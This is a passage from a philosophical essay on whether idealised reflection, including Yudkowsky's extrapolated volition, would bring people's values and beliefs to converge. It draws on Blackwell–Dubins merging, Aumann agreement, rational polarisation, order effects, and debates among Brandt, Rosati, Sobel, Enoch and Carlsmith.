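David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that different starting points can stop mattering too. Their theorem, which is stated in QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions*, is about two people, Anna and Ben, who watch the same stream of data for ever. If Anna gives zero probability to every event that Ben gives zero probability, she is certain that their opinions will merge, which means that the largest gap between their probabilities for any event will shrink to zero. If the reverse also holds, so that they agree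 about which events are possible, Ben is certain of this as well.

This condition is easy to break. Suppose Anna and Ben watch repeated tosses of a coin to judge whether it is exactly fair. Anna starts with a 30% probability that it is, and spreads the other 70% evenly over every possible bias. Ben spreads all his probability evenly, so he gives zero probability to any exact chance of heads, including a half. If the coin is fair, Anna will become almost certain that it is and Ben will stay at zero, even though they will make nearly the same predictions about the next toss.

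Nielsen and Stewart prove a general result about such cases. If the evidence eventually settles every question at issue, Anna must expect that her opinions will either merge with Ben's or become completely opposed to his on something. In the coin example, she gives merging a probability of 70% and complete opposition 30%.

There are too many possible biases for anyone to give each a positive probability, so Ben isn't being dogmatic when he gives some of them zero. Nielsen and Stewart conclude that rationality doesn't require people to agree about what is possible. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* likewise argues that a theory of learning needs substantive restrictions on people's initial beliefs. A theory of ideal reflection could impose such restrictions, but it would have to justify them.

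The theorem also establishes only what the reasoner is certain of. Nielsen and Stewart quote the philosopher Clark Glymour's complaint about a related theorem, in which a Bayesian's opinions converge to the truth. Glymour says it shows only that rational Bayesians are certain they will reach the truth, not that they will.

Robert Aumann's agreement theorem applies to a single moment rather than an endless future. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Unlike Blackwell and Dubins, Aumann does not require the two people to have seen the same evidence. If Anna has read one set of studies and Ben another, they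 need only learn each other's conclusions and that neither conclusion changes as a result.

This theorem assumes that two people are Bayesians, that each knows this about the other, and that they share a prior, meaning they would have agreed before they had any evidence. Actual people don't obviously share a prior, so a defender of Yudkowsky's proposal can't simply rely on the theorem to make everyone's idealised self agree about the facts. A machine could give the idealised selves the same prior, but its designers would have to decide which one.

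### A source that nobody can check

Suppose Anna and Ben both give H a probability of 0.5. They hear endless reports about H from a single source, and they disagree about how good the source is. Anna gives 0.9 to its being right 80% of the time and 0.1 to its being right only 20% of the time. Ben reverses these weights. Neither thinks that the quality of the source depends on whether H is true, so they start with these probabilities:

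| Possibility | Anna | Ben | Share of reports that say H |
|---|---|---|---|
| H is true and the source is right 80% of the time | 0.45 | 0.05 | 80% |
| H is true and the source is right 20% of the time | 0.05 | 0.45 | 20% |
| H is false and the source is right 80% of the time | 0.45 | 0.05 | 20% |
| H is false and the source is right 20% of the time | 0.05 | 0.45 | 80% |

Eighty per cent of the reports say H, which rules out the two middle rows. Anna is left with 0.45 on H being true and 0.05 on H being false, so she settles at 0.9. Ben is left with 0.05 and 0.45, so he settles at 0.1. A single report that H is true would have moved Anna to 0.74 and Ben to 0.26. After ten reports, eight of them for H, both would be within 0.001 of their final opinions, and further reports would change almost nothing.

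Neither has made a mistake. They agreed about H at first, heard the same reports and updated correctly, and the order of the reports made no difference. Their opinions settle at values that depend on where they started. If only 20% of the reports had said H, Anna would have ended at 0.1 and Ben at 0.9, so both knew from the start that they would end up far apart.

This doesn't contradict Blackwell and Dubins. Anna and Ben agree about what is possible, since each gives some probability to all four rows, and they come to agree about future reports, with both expecting 80% of them to say H. But they never get evidence that settles whether H is true. They could get it if they were able to test the source on questions whose answers they already knew, as one might test a thermometer in boiling water.

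*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows how general the problem is. People can end up disagreeing a great deal even if they are only very slightly unsure how reliable their evidence is. This matters because economists often assume that people with long shared experience will hold similar beliefs. The usual justification is that people will all learn the truth from enough evidence, provided they know how reliable it is.

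Suppose Anna is 99% sure that the source is right between 80.5% and 81.5% of the time, and Ben is 99% sure that it is right between 78.5% and 79.5% of the time. Each gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that its accuracy is anywhere from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely. If the source reports H 81% of the time, Anna becomes almost certain of H. Ben can explain that figure only by his 1% possibility, under which it is equally likely whether H is true or false, so he stays at 0.5. Beforehand, each was nearly certain of learning the truth and that the other would not.

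Ben's reaction looks odd, because someone who expected 79% and saw 81% would normally conclude that the source was a little better than he had thought. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider doubts that tail off gradually, and the result depends on how fast. If the doubts tail off exponentially or faster, as a bell curve does, Anna and Ben will nearly agree when their doubts are small. If they shrink only in inverse proportion to a power of the distance from the accuracy each expects, such as its square or cube, some disagreement remains however small the doubts are. By the paper's formula, when the doubts fall off with the square of the distance, people who expect 81% and 79% accuracy end up only about 0.001 apart, while people who expect 90% and 70% end up about 0.1 apart. Uncertainty about a source can therefore prevent agreement, but the remaining disagreement is larger when people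 start with quite different views of the source.

These disagreements also require people to take seriously the possibility that reports in favour of H count against it. If Anna and Ben had wondered only whether the source was right 80% or 50% of the time, a run in which 80% of reports favoured H would have convinced them both that the source was good and that H was true. Acemoglu and colleagues defend allowing for this possibility with the example of a university president who is considering someone for promotion and hears from a colleague that a journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers in the journal would impress her, and five would impress her more, but if the candidate had 2,000, she would start to doubt what she had heard about the journal.

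They also prove that when people's doubts about the source are small enough, their opinions can stay close together for an arbitrarily long time before moving apart. Coarse features of the evidence bring the opinions together, and finer features, which take much longer to show up, then separate them. This matters for any procedure that has to stop at some point. Yudkowsky's machine would presumably extrapolate people's reflection for a finite time, so it might find agreement that would have disappeared if it had continued.

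### Reasonable ways to move apart

Anna and Ben start in agreement, whereas the experiments that people cite as evidence of bias involve opponents, who reportedly move further apart after seeing the same mixed evidence. Later experiments cast doubt on how often this happens, but it is still worth knowing whether moving apart in this way would be unreasonable.

Thomas Kelly thinks that divergence need not be unreasonable. *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (Kelly, 2008) begins with a dogmatist who clearly is unreasonable. He believes that the death penalty deters murder, infers that any evidence to the contrary must be misleading, and ignores it. If two equally reliable authorities disagreed, he would believe whichever he happened to consult first. Kelly objects that the order in which someone acquires evidence can't make such a difference to what he is justified in believing.

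But people in the experiments examined unwelcome evidence more closely than other evidence, which Kelly argues is quite different from ignoring it. Suppose Cebes doubts that the soul is immortal, so he checks Socrates' argument for immortality with unusual care and finds an equivocation. He would not have found it if he had liked the conclusion, but it is still as good a reason for him to reject the argument as it would be for anyone else.

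The same thing happens with explanations. Suppose that a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour without it. A supporter of the death penalty takes this as evidence of deterrence and thinks no more about it. An opponent looks for another explanation and finds a plausible one. Kelly assumes that the support a fact gives to a hypothesis depends on which rival explanations one is aware of. If that is right, the opponent should give the fact less weight than the supporter does, and both can be reasonable. They have the same data but differ in what Kelly calls evidence in the broad sense, which includes the hypotheses they have thought of. He compares them to scientists, who put far more work into explaining anomalies than into finding new explanations for what their theory already covers.

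Kelly accepts that this makes people's views path-dependent. The order in which they learn things affects what they look for, and so what evidence they end up with. He doesn't think this alone makes their beliefs unreasonable, but he says anyone who knows about the mechanism should correct for it by becoming less confident of the beliefs it has probably favoured. This seriously limits how far his account applies to ideal reflection, because an ideal reasoner knows her own psychology. She has also considered every rival explanation, if that is possible, so the order in which she thought of them would no longer matter.

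In other accounts, opponents scrutinise evidence equally but hold different background beliefs. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) used this idea to give a Bayesian explanation of some of the earlier polarisation experiments. They rely on the key assumption that people's other beliefs can reverse the direction in which a piece of evidence points. Nielsen and Stewart give a simple example. Two polling experts are following an election with four candidates, two from each party. One expert gives the first party a 42% chance of winning, and the other gives it 58%. They then learn who has won the primaries. The less optimistic expert thinks the first party has chosen its weaker candidate and the other party has chosen its stronger one, so she lowers her estimate to 33%. The other expert thinks the first party has chosen the strongest of the four candidates, so he raises his to 67%.

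Benoît and Dubra (2019) also use evidence whose meaning depends on a further question, and they offer a reason why people who already favour a view would tend to read such evidence as supporting it. Suppose a nuclear reactor develops a fault and its safety systems contain it. This reassures someone who thinks such systems rarely fail, and alarms someone who thinks the containment was lucky. If the two have heard of similar incidents before, the first probably already thinks nuclear power is safe and the second that it is dangerous, so the new incident pushes them further apart. The key assumption is that each person's present opinion comes partly from having read earlier evidence the way they read this incident.

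This explanation is plausible for actual people, but an ideal reasoner would presumably also know how often safety systems fail, and two people who both knew that would interpret the incident the same way. We can also excuse almost any polarisation after the fact by citing background beliefs, so it matters whether people really held those beliefs beforehand.

In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) objects on different grounds that these accounts do not explain why polarisation is predictable. The polling experts could not have predicted that they would move apart as they did. If the other two candidates had won their primaries, the less optimistic expert would have risen to 50% and the other would have fallen to 33%. Dorst shows that this holds for every standard Bayesian model. A Bayesian's present probability must equal her own estimate of what it will be after she learns more. If she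 expected the evidence to make her more confident, she should be more confident already.

Real people can often predict which way their views will move. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate study. Most students at Oxford accepted a distinction between statements true because of their meaning and statements true because of how the world is, and most at Harvard rejected it. Cohen had no opinion, but he could tell which one he would probably acquire at each place, even though his choice of university was no evidence about the distinction. His case is close to what a subjectivist has to worry about, because it concerns two possible futures of one person.

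Dorst argues that even predictable polarisation can be rational if some evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a person should be unsure how to respond to it. In his example, someone has to judge whether a string of letters with gaps can be completed to make a word. If she finds a word, she should be certain that it can, but if she doesn't, she may reasonably wonder whether she has missed something she should have seen.

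Suppose half of all such strings can be completed, and she finds the word in half of those, or a quarter of all the puzzles. In the remaining three quarters, a standard Bayesian would lower her probability to one third, which keeps her average probability over all the puzzles at 0.5. If she is unsure what her failure shows and lowers it only to 0.45, the average rises to about 0.59. Over many puzzles, she will predictably become confident that more than half can be completed, although she began by thinking that about half could.

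Dorst proves that someone can expect each step of such a process to make her more accurate, even though she can predict that the whole series will lead her to opinions she now thinks are wrong. He applies this to political argument. People find it easier to spot flaws in arguments against their own side. Finding a flaw gives them clear evidence, but failing to find one is ambiguous. So they may reasonably grow more confident in the side they started on, even if they are trying to get at the truth at each step.

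The obvious objection is that the person in the example should have gone down to one third. If she knows how often she misses words, then "I looked and found nothing" seems to be unambiguous evidence. Dorst's answer depends on the claim that a rational person can be unsure what her own evidence supports. That seems right for human beings, but less clear for an ideal reasoner. With unlimited powers of thought, she would find every word and every flaw, so finding nothing would no longer be ambiguous.

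### When misreading leads to certainty

In all these accounts, people respond properly to the evidence they have. The economists Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag (1999) modelled someone who does not. She updates like a Bayesian, but she sometimes unknowingly misreads evidence against the view she currently favours as support for it.

Suppose that H is true, that each report is right 80% of the time, and that she knows this figure. She starts undecided and misreads half of the reports that contradict her current view as supporting it. If the early reports mislead her, she will come to favour the false answer. While she favours it, 20% of reports support it and she misreads half of the other 80%, so she takes 60% of all reports to be on her side. Her confidence in the false answer will therefore tend to grow. With these figures, the chance that she becomes permanently convinced of it is about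 9%. That chance is 39% if the first report is misleading and only 1% if it is correct. An unbiased person who heard the same reports would almost surely learn the truth.

With reports of this quality, her error becomes permanent only if she misreads more than 37.5% of the unwelcome ones. If the reports were right only 60% of the time, that threshold would fall to one in six. So a bias that is harmless when the evidence is strong can make an error permanent when the evidence is weak.

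Unlike the person in Rabin and Schrag's model, neither Anna nor Ben becomes certain, and each allows a 10% chance of being wrong. More importantly, the person in the model could find her mistake by counting the original reports again. She might suspect it even without doing so, since she seems to be getting 60% support from a source that should give her 80%. Anna and Ben could reread every report without changing their minds. An idealisation procedure that removed misreading would therefore correct her mistake but wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

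### From facts to values

The theorems about merging assume that there is a fact, such as whether a hypothesis is true, and that people receive evidence whose probability depends on it. Anyone using them to show that moral opinions would converge has to say what the moral fact is and how it affects the evidence.

A moral realist thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone would want, so on her view there are at least facts for moral intuitions to be right about. She might then assume that these intuitions are right more often than not. But that assumption is hard to test, because we can check a moral intuition only against other moral intuitions or theories that rest on them. We have no independent check of the kind that boiling water provides for a thermometer.

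Suppose Anna and Ben are asking whether it is permissible to eat meat, and both start with a credence of 0.5 that it is. Anna gives 0.9 to the view that intuitions are a decent guide, so that 80% of people will favour the correct answer. Ben gives 0.9 to the view that habit and appetite would lead 80% of people to approve of eating meat whether or not it was permissible. Each gives the other's view 0.1. They ask a very large number of people, and 80% approve. Anna settles at 0.91 and Ben at 0.53. Asking more people won't bring them closer. This disagreement only requires them to think that intuitions might be the same in either case, not that intuitions point the wrong way, and both may be free of bias.

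The realist can accept this. She can say that there is a right answer and that Ben, or perhaps Anna, was unlucky to start where the evidence doesn't lead to it. She loses any guarantee that reflection will reveal moral truths, but her theory did not say that reflection makes them true.

Some realists think moral truths are more like mathematical ones, which do not produce evidence as a murder rate does, and that people discover them by argument. If so, the theorems are even less useful, because a standard Bayesian already sees every logical consequence of her beliefs and could learn nothing from an argument. Most moral deliberation consists of working out such consequences.

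An idealising subjectivist has a harder time finding a suitable fact. She could let H be the claim that she would want something after ideal reflection, and treat her present reactions as evidence about H. But this assumes that H is already either true or false. That is the point in dispute, and a theorem that takes it as a premise can't establish it. If Anna and Ben are two possible versions of the same person, formed by different upbringings, there may be no fact that either of them could be wrong about.

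She could instead apply the theorems only to ordinary facts. In the usual Bayesian theory of choice, a person's probabilities change as she learns, but her basic preferences about outcomes don't. If two versions of her have the same basic preferences and come to agree about all the facts, they will want the same things, however they reached that agreement. Her deliberation would then have a coherent limit. This would handle the petrol example, and probably the pineapple one too, if we treat tasting pineapple as discovering a taste she already had.

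If the procedure can change only a person's beliefs, reflection can never change what she fundamentally cares about. But Williams counted it as deliberation when someone imagines an outcome so vividly that she stops wanting it, and Yudkowsky wanted to know what people would value if they had grown up further. If the procedure can also change her basic preferences, the theorems about merging beliefs no longer apply, and being unbiased about the evidence does not determine how her preferences should change.

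Railton's theory avoids some of these problems because A+ knows the facts, including how reliable every source is, and doesn't have to infer them from unreliable reports. He and another fully informed person could not still assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the claim that executions deter murder. This solution isn't available for moral questions. Firth excluded moral facts from the ideal observer's knowledge to avoid circularity, and for a subjectivist there are no moral facts to know until the idealised person has reacted to everything else.

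## Full information and the order in which it is learned

An unreliable source misled Anna or Ben, but it could not mislead someone who already knew every fact. Idealising subjectivists, however, need the facts to shape what she wants as well as correct her beliefs, and their effect on her desires may depend on how she takes them in and in what order.

Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of full information to two intuitions. One is that a person's good must be linked to what motivates her. The other, which he calls the epistemic intuition, is that we should set aside the motivations she has only because she misunderstands her situation or knows too little about it. Full-information theories try to respect both. The two can conflict, though, because the more someone learns, the less her motivations may resemble the ones she has now.

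### Picturing the facts again and again

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational, whatever it is a desire for, if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at moments when they could make a difference. He relied on the psychology of conditioning. Suppose a man dreads all dogs because one bit him in childhood. Telling him once that most dogs are harmless may do nothing. If he pictures this fact vividly every time he meets a dog, the dread should fade, and Brandt would then call it irrational. Brandt did not let anyone steer the person with praise, threats or moral language, because he wanted the procedure to be value-free.

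J. David Velleman objected in 1988 that a person can represent the same facts vividly in many ways, with different effects on her desires. For example, a woman deciding whether to give a kidney to a stranger could picture the surgeon's knife, the stranger going home to his children, or a chart of how earlier donors have fared. All three are accurate, but the first would probably put her off and the second would probably encourage her. The instruction to be as vivid as possible doesn't determine which she should use, though if anything it favours whichever is easiest to picture.

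If she uses all of the pictures, in the spirit of full information, Velleman's problem becomes one about order. Suppose each picture always moved her halfway towards refusing or agreeing, like the arguments in the simple model. Her preference would then depend on which picture came last, however often she repeated them. Brandt's repetition would help if each picture had less effect every time, since her preference would eventually stop changing. But the first picture might then have a permanent advantage, because she imagined it while she was still easy to sway.

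### Living every life

For a theory of well-being, the most important facts are about what different lives would be like. Rosati (1995) groups Brandt's and Railton's theories together as "Ideal Advisor" accounts, and explains that they seem to offer a way to compare very different lives. The lives of a nun and a concert pianist, for example, are good in such different ways that it is hard to see how anyone could compare them. On an Ideal Advisor account, one of them is better for a person if a version of her who knew both would prefer it for her, even if her actual self could never find this out. The two lives might also tie.

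In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argued that no single person could know all her possible lives in the way such accounts require. (He later defended idealisation against Enoch, so he was not hostile to the whole project.) Some lives, he thought, can't be appreciated from a description, and the adviser would need to experience them herself. But if she lives them one after another, the earlier lives affect what she can learn from the later ones. Sobel's example is the life of an Amish person who doesn't know what the rest of society has to offer. An adviser who has already been a concert pianist can't find out what that life is like, because not knowing the alternatives is part of it. If she lived the Amish life first, she might hear her first concert as someone who had grown up distrusting such things.

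She could instead forget each life before starting the next. Each would then be fresh, so their order would make no difference. But she can't compare lives she has forgotten, so at the end she needs all the memories back. As a nun she thought applause was vanity, and as a pianist she thought the convent was a waste of her talent. Remembering both verdicts isn't enough for her to know which to accept, and she now compares them from an outlook that neither life gave her. If the memories return one at a time, their order may affect the comparison. If they all return at once, it is very hard to say what a human being would make of them, or whether she could reach only one conclusion.

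This objection is much weaker for everyday choices. An adult can judge fairly well whether she was happy at seven, although she can't be seven again and later events have affected her memories. Someone choosing between two similar jobs could probably learn enough about both from a few weeks in each, and the order would hardly matter. The difficulty is greatest when a person also learns new standards for judging lives by living a certain way, and an Ideal Advisor seemed most useful in those cases.

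Yudkowsky imposed much the same requirement on extrapolated volition. In the comments on his *The Meaning of Right* (2008), a reader asked whether extrapolation would really turn a father against having his daughter's clitoris cut off. Yudkowsky replied that we should at least imagine the father knowing the lives his daughter might lead "as though he had lived them himself". Another reader pointed out that women who have undergone the cutting are commonly the ones who do it. The reply was that these women don't know the true difference between the two lives. This seems right, since each of them has lived only one. If Sobel is correct, nobody could know the difference in quite the way Yudkowsky wanted, because the first life would affect how they experienced the second. That may not matter here, since it is hard to believe that someone who knew both lives would choose the cutting, whatever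 order she learned them in.

### An adviser one might not recognise

Even if an adviser could hold all this knowledge at once, Rosati doubts that her preferences would have authority for the actual person. One of Rosati's premises, Norlin (1995) reports in a review, is that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. But understanding some lives from the inside takes a certain kind of character. A devout woman finds things in prayer that a restless sceptic would miss, and the sceptic may enjoy freedoms that seem empty to the devout woman. An adviser who fully appreciated both lives would need both characters, and she might then have no single point of view from which to advise. Giving her only one of the characters would partly decide what she recommends.

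Rosati also argues that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motivations, and so can't properly deal with the question of what kind of person to be. Someone may have an ideal of herself that conflicts with most of what now moves her. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* replies that such ideals can count as part of her motivations. That seems a good answer for the ideals she already has. But ideals can change with experience as much as desires can, and an adviser whose ideals had changed too would be no easier to recognise.

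In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave an extreme example of such an adviser. No human brain could hold full information, so he imagined a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, called "galaxy Joe". Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of tiny mirrored machines computing something that the actual Joe has no concept of. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. The actual Joe would rather have a world of puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a terrible mistake.

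By hypothesis, the actual Joe would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same process. Carlsmith does not think this settles the matter. He imagines a novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, that regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this can predict that she would approve of egoism after reading the novel, and still wonder whether reading it would teach her something or only change her values.

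A reader of *The Meaning of Right* who used the name TGGP responded more bluntly. If a computer could prove that he would devote his life to cleaning outhouses after hearing every argument, he wrote, so much the worse for that version of him: "He's not in charge, I am." A subjectivist can't accept this as it stands, because the man who is about to drink petrol could say the same to anyone who tried to stop him. But advice about the petrol serves that man's existing desire for gin, while TGGP may have no present desire that advice to clean outhouses would serve. An informed self seems to have the most authority when its advice stays close to the person's present concerns, and in those cases a modest amount of information would often have been enough.

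### Marcello's objection

In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky proposed that "right" refers to something like a very large calculation. It includes the things a person values now, such as happiness, survival and justice, and the arguments that would change those values if she heard them. On this view, two people arguing about what is right are comparing their estimates of what they would believe if they knew all the empirical facts and had a million years to think.

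A commenter named Marcello doubted that this million-year opinion exists, even for one person. He argued that the order in which someone heard the arguments, or "the mood you were in upon hearing them", could influence which ones they came to trust. He wrote that human values are "god-shatter, not Peano Arithmetic". God-shatter was Yudkowsky's name for the jumble of motives that evolution left in people, and Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. People who calculate correctly from those axioms always get the same sums, but people who reason from a jumble of motives may not reach the same conclusions.

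Marcello's objection also applies to whoever carries out the extrapolation. When someone faces a moral dilemma, parts of her mind pull in different directions until one wins. Which one wins might depend on whether she has just had coffee. A perfect simulation of her brain would show what she decides with and without the coffee, but not which decision to count. Whoever carries out the extrapolation would have to choose, and that choice looks like a moral judgement. Marcello then asked what to do if there is more than one "basin of attraction", or none. A basin of attraction is a region of possible views from which further reflection always leads to the same end point.

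Yudkowsky repeated his view that a machine should act only where coherence exists, but this doesn't solve the problem for a theory of what "right" means. If the arguments that would move a person depend on what she has already heard, the phrase "the arguments that would move her" doesn't specify a single calculation.

The computer engineer Wei Dai asked why anyone should expect coherence, given that very few of the possible ways to process a series of inputs produce the same result in every order. He also asked readers to imagine a superintelligent machine looking for an argument that would convert someone to a particular morality and make her ignore every later argument against it. If the machine could find one, it could perhaps find another that converted someone else to the opposite morality. Each person would then hold a stable view that depended on which argument they heard first. No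 one has shown that such arguments exist. But experiments have found that the order in which people consider moral cases affects their judgments, even when they are philosophers, which suggests that people don't process these cases in one of the few ways that would guarantee the same result in every order.

Carlsmith found the same kind of path dependence in ordinary life. In his example, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency and is about to start work as a doctor in another state. You move there with her, read Seneca and begin to spend time with libertarians. An idealised version of you would eventually read everyone else's books too, but by then Suzy and Seneca would have helped to form the person reading them.

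We could avoid an arbitrary order of learning by imagining a galaxy Joe who simply has all the information, but then we would have no reason to pick one such being as Joe's ideal self. Carlsmith argues that many different beings would fit that description. They would all know the same facts and descend in some sense from the same man, but they could want different things, since the facts alone don't determine what to want.

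### Would awareness of order help?

Some defenders of extrapolated volition think the objection disappears once the idealised person knows about order effects. Full information includes information about her own psychology, so she would notice the effect. Most people don't want their values to depend on which argument they heard first, so she would dislike it and keep reflecting until she found stable values.

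This must be right in some cases. Suppose she discovers that she condemned flipping the switch only because she had just read about a man being pushed to his death, and she can find no other reason for the verdict. She can then withdraw it. If she knows that she is more sympathetic to arguments she hears early, she can return to the later ones when she is fresh.

It is less clear what she should do when every order leaves her with reasons she finds convincing. Two versions of her might hear the same arguments in different orders and reach opposite conclusions about eating meat. If they met, neither could offer the other a new argument. Each could only point out that a different order would have led her to a different conclusion. A subjectivist can't say that at least one of them must be wrong, because on a subjectivist view there was no correct answer for either of them to miss.

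Awareness has similar limits in the example about factory-farmed chicken, where the agent has to give up whichever of her three claims she considers last. If she knows this before she starts, she won't mistake an effect of the order for a discovery about meat, but she will still have to choose which claim to drop. She might keep the principle about suffering because principles matter more than verdicts, or keep her verdict on the chicken because a principle with bad consequences must be false. Both policies have able defenders, and which one persuades her may depend on whose case she heard first. Carlsmith also raises the possibility that someone's choice of method for working out his values might vary with the weather, his breakfast or the books he has read, and that his answer to which of those choices best represents him might vary in the same way.

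People also don't always object when they learn that their values depend on the order of their experiences. Carlsmith points out that people who had grown up in a different town or family would have become attached to that one instead. A woman may know that she would have loved someone else if she had met him first, and see no reason to love her husband less. So an idealised person might fully understand an order effect and still keep the value it produced. The reply assumes that she would want to remove such effects, which is plausible for her view of the trolley problem but much less so for her loyalties.

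### Averaging over every order

If no order is privileged, perhaps we should use them all. One participant in the discussion of Marcello's comment suggested that a machine could weight each basin by the proportion of starting points and orderings that lead to it. This sounds impartial and would prevent any single accident from deciding the outcome, but the outcome would still depend heavily on the weights and on how the results are combined.

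Suppose we keep whatever the person would accept in most orders. In the chicken example there are six orders, and each of the three claims comes last, and is rejected, in two of them. Each claim therefore survives in four of the six orders, so we would keep all three, but the three are inconsistent together. If we count complete sets of views instead, we get a three-way tie.

If we give every order equal weight, the average also depends on how we count arguments. In an extreme case, the first argument someone hears decides her final view. If there is one argument for eating meat and one against, half of the orders lead to each conclusion. If we divide the argument against into two, one about pain and one about confinement, two thirds of the orders lead to the conclusion against eating meat, even though no new consideration has been added.

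Many orders also make little sense, because a reply comes before the argument it answers. With ten arguments and one reply to each, only 1 order in 1,024 puts every reply after its argument. An average over all the orders would consist almost entirely of orders that no sensible teacher would choose, and leaving those out requires a standard for what counts as sensible. If the list of arguments never ends, the orders can't be weighted equally, because each argument would need the same chance of coming first, second, third and so on. If that chance is above zero, the chances add up to more than 1, and if it is zero, the argument never comes up.

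We could instead weight each order by how likely the person was to learn things in that order. This would keep the result connected to her actual life, as the first of Loeb's intuitions requires. But if she came from a devout town, the priest would probably have reached her before the sceptics did, so her religious end points would be weighted heavily. Idealisation was supposed to reduce the influence of accidents like that.

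Averaging is clearly justified when there is something to estimate, as in the ice cream test, where the distortions from different orders should roughly cancel out. If no moral view exists before deliberation, the different orders have nothing to distort, and it is hard to say what their average would estimate. Another commenter, writing about ten years after Marcello, said he would be fairly happy with an end point drawn at random from a set of reasonable procedures. That may be a sensible way to choose between end points, but it doesn't make the chosen one correct.

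None of this would matter much if nearly every order led to the same place, since any reasonable weights would then give the same answer. Some defenders expect this. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* quotes one who thinks there should be a "path-independent attractor-well", with the caveat that nobody expects everyone to agree about vanilla and chocolate. In reply to a similar suggestion, Wei Dai said that such agreement might be morally irrelevant. Human minds didn't evolve to hear every possible moral argument, so the shared end point could be an accident, and it might horrify us now. He asked whether defenders would accept the result if it were voluntary human extinction.

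It is also very difficult to find out whether learning the same information in different orders would lead to the same preferences. The participant who proposed weighting the basins noted that the extrapolations people have imagined are all short, perhaps fewer than a thousand steps, and that most of them seem to cohere. A machine would have to carry out far longer ones, which might never reach a stable result.

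## What counts as a bias when there is no independent answer

Defenders of ideal reflection explain the evidence about order and polarisation by saying that people diverge because they are biased, and that an ideal person would have no biases. Unbiased people can disagree too, as Anna and Ben did, but bias might still account for much of the divergence in experiments. To use this explanation, defenders need a way to tell a person's biases from her values.

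### Errors with nothing to compare them to

A kitchen scale that adds 50 grams to every reading is biased because the flour on it has a weight that doesn't depend on the reading. An idealising subjectivist can't identify moral biases by this kind of comparison, because on her view there is no right answer to compare a judgement with until the biases have been removed.

Behaviour alone can't show whether a choice reflects a bias or a preference. Suppose a woman always rents whichever flat she saw first. She may want the best flat but let first impressions distort her judgement, or she may like sticking with her first choice and be getting exactly what she wants. Both explanations fit everything she does. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that, without normative assumptions, nobody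 can work out from a person's behaviour both what she prefers and how rational she is.

In 2005 Enoch argued that theorists who make value depend on ideal attitudes can't justify idealising at all. Sobel summarises four justifications that Enoch considered, with his answer to each:

- *Accuracy.* Better conditions might make desires more accurate, but Enoch's comparison with the watch rules this out for subjectivists.
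- *Plausible verdicts.* Idealised desires give more sensible results than actual ones. But philosophers could construct many theories that match our verdicts, so a theory needs something else in its favour.
- *Ordinary practice.* David Lewis noted that when we wonder whether something is good, we try to imagine it more fully. Enoch thinks we do this because we believe, perhaps wrongly, that it helps us detect values that are already there.
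- *Reform.* A subjectivist can admit that ordinary thinking about value is confused, and propose a replacement that keeps the useful parts. Enoch concedes that his argument does not refute this.

His concession matters because Railton, Brandt and Lewis all offered their theories as reforms. But a reformer still has to decide which parts of the practice are useful, and people will disagree about, for example, whether to keep the habit of discounting disgust.

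### Replies to Enoch

Sobel's own justification differs from these four. Suppose a woman longs to be a lighthouse keeper because she imagines long evenings of reading, when the job is mostly painting and paperwork. In one sense she wants the job, but as she falsely imagines it. Sobel argues that a desire is more genuinely for its object if it would survive an accurate picture of that object, and that subjectivists can therefore give desires that pass this test special authority without assuming any independent values. He also denies that subjectivists should naturally start from actual desires. He says someone would be a "genuinely weird person" if they refused to ask locals about restaurants because the resulting desires would seem alien.

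This is a good reason to remove false beliefs, but not much else. Someone who pictures the lighthouse accurately may still be stubborn, squeamish or devoted to her brother without being wrong about the job. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a reply to Sobel, observes that theorists of this kind usually count only some of our actual responses.

In *Fittingness and Idealization*, Kauppinen revives an answer from David Hume and Adam Smith, on which a bias is a disposition that gets in the way of solving a practical problem. People run into these problems when they act on their immediate reactions, and they solve them by discounting some reactions and relying on others. For example, if everyone judged a quarrel by sympathy with their own friends, they could never settle it, so they ask how an impartial spectator would feel. Different problems call for different ideal judges. Kauppinen's imagined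 pop star Lady Giga, who dresses inventively and is mean to her assistants, is admirable aesthetically but not morally.

This explains why partiality can be a fault in a judge but not in a husband, without assuming an independent moral truth. But practical problems often have several solutions. A spectator who adds up everyone's happiness could settle quarrels, and so could one who puts the worst-off first. Kauppinen's account explains why people correct their reactions, but it may not single out one set of corrections.

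Other subjectivists do without idealisation. Donald Hubin, whom Sobel discusses, relies on what people now want for its own sake and uses information only to work out how to get it. On this view, if getting something disappoints a person, that is a sign she never wanted it for its own sake. Stéphane Lemaire argues, in an abstract on PhilArchive, that subjectivism about well-being should stick strictly to actual attitudes. Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, argues that a simpler subjectivism can answer the question that led Marko Jurjako to include idealisation in his theory.

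Enoch thinks that even Hubin must justify counting some actual desires and ignoring others. Hubin's approach also offers little help to someone whose basic desires conflict, and such conflicts were a large part of the reason for appealing to reflection.

### Three ways to choose the procedure

Carlsmith considers three ways of deciding which idealisation procedure has authority over someone. We could decide without consulting her attitudes, by consulting her actual attitudes, or by consulting the attitudes she would have after idealisation.

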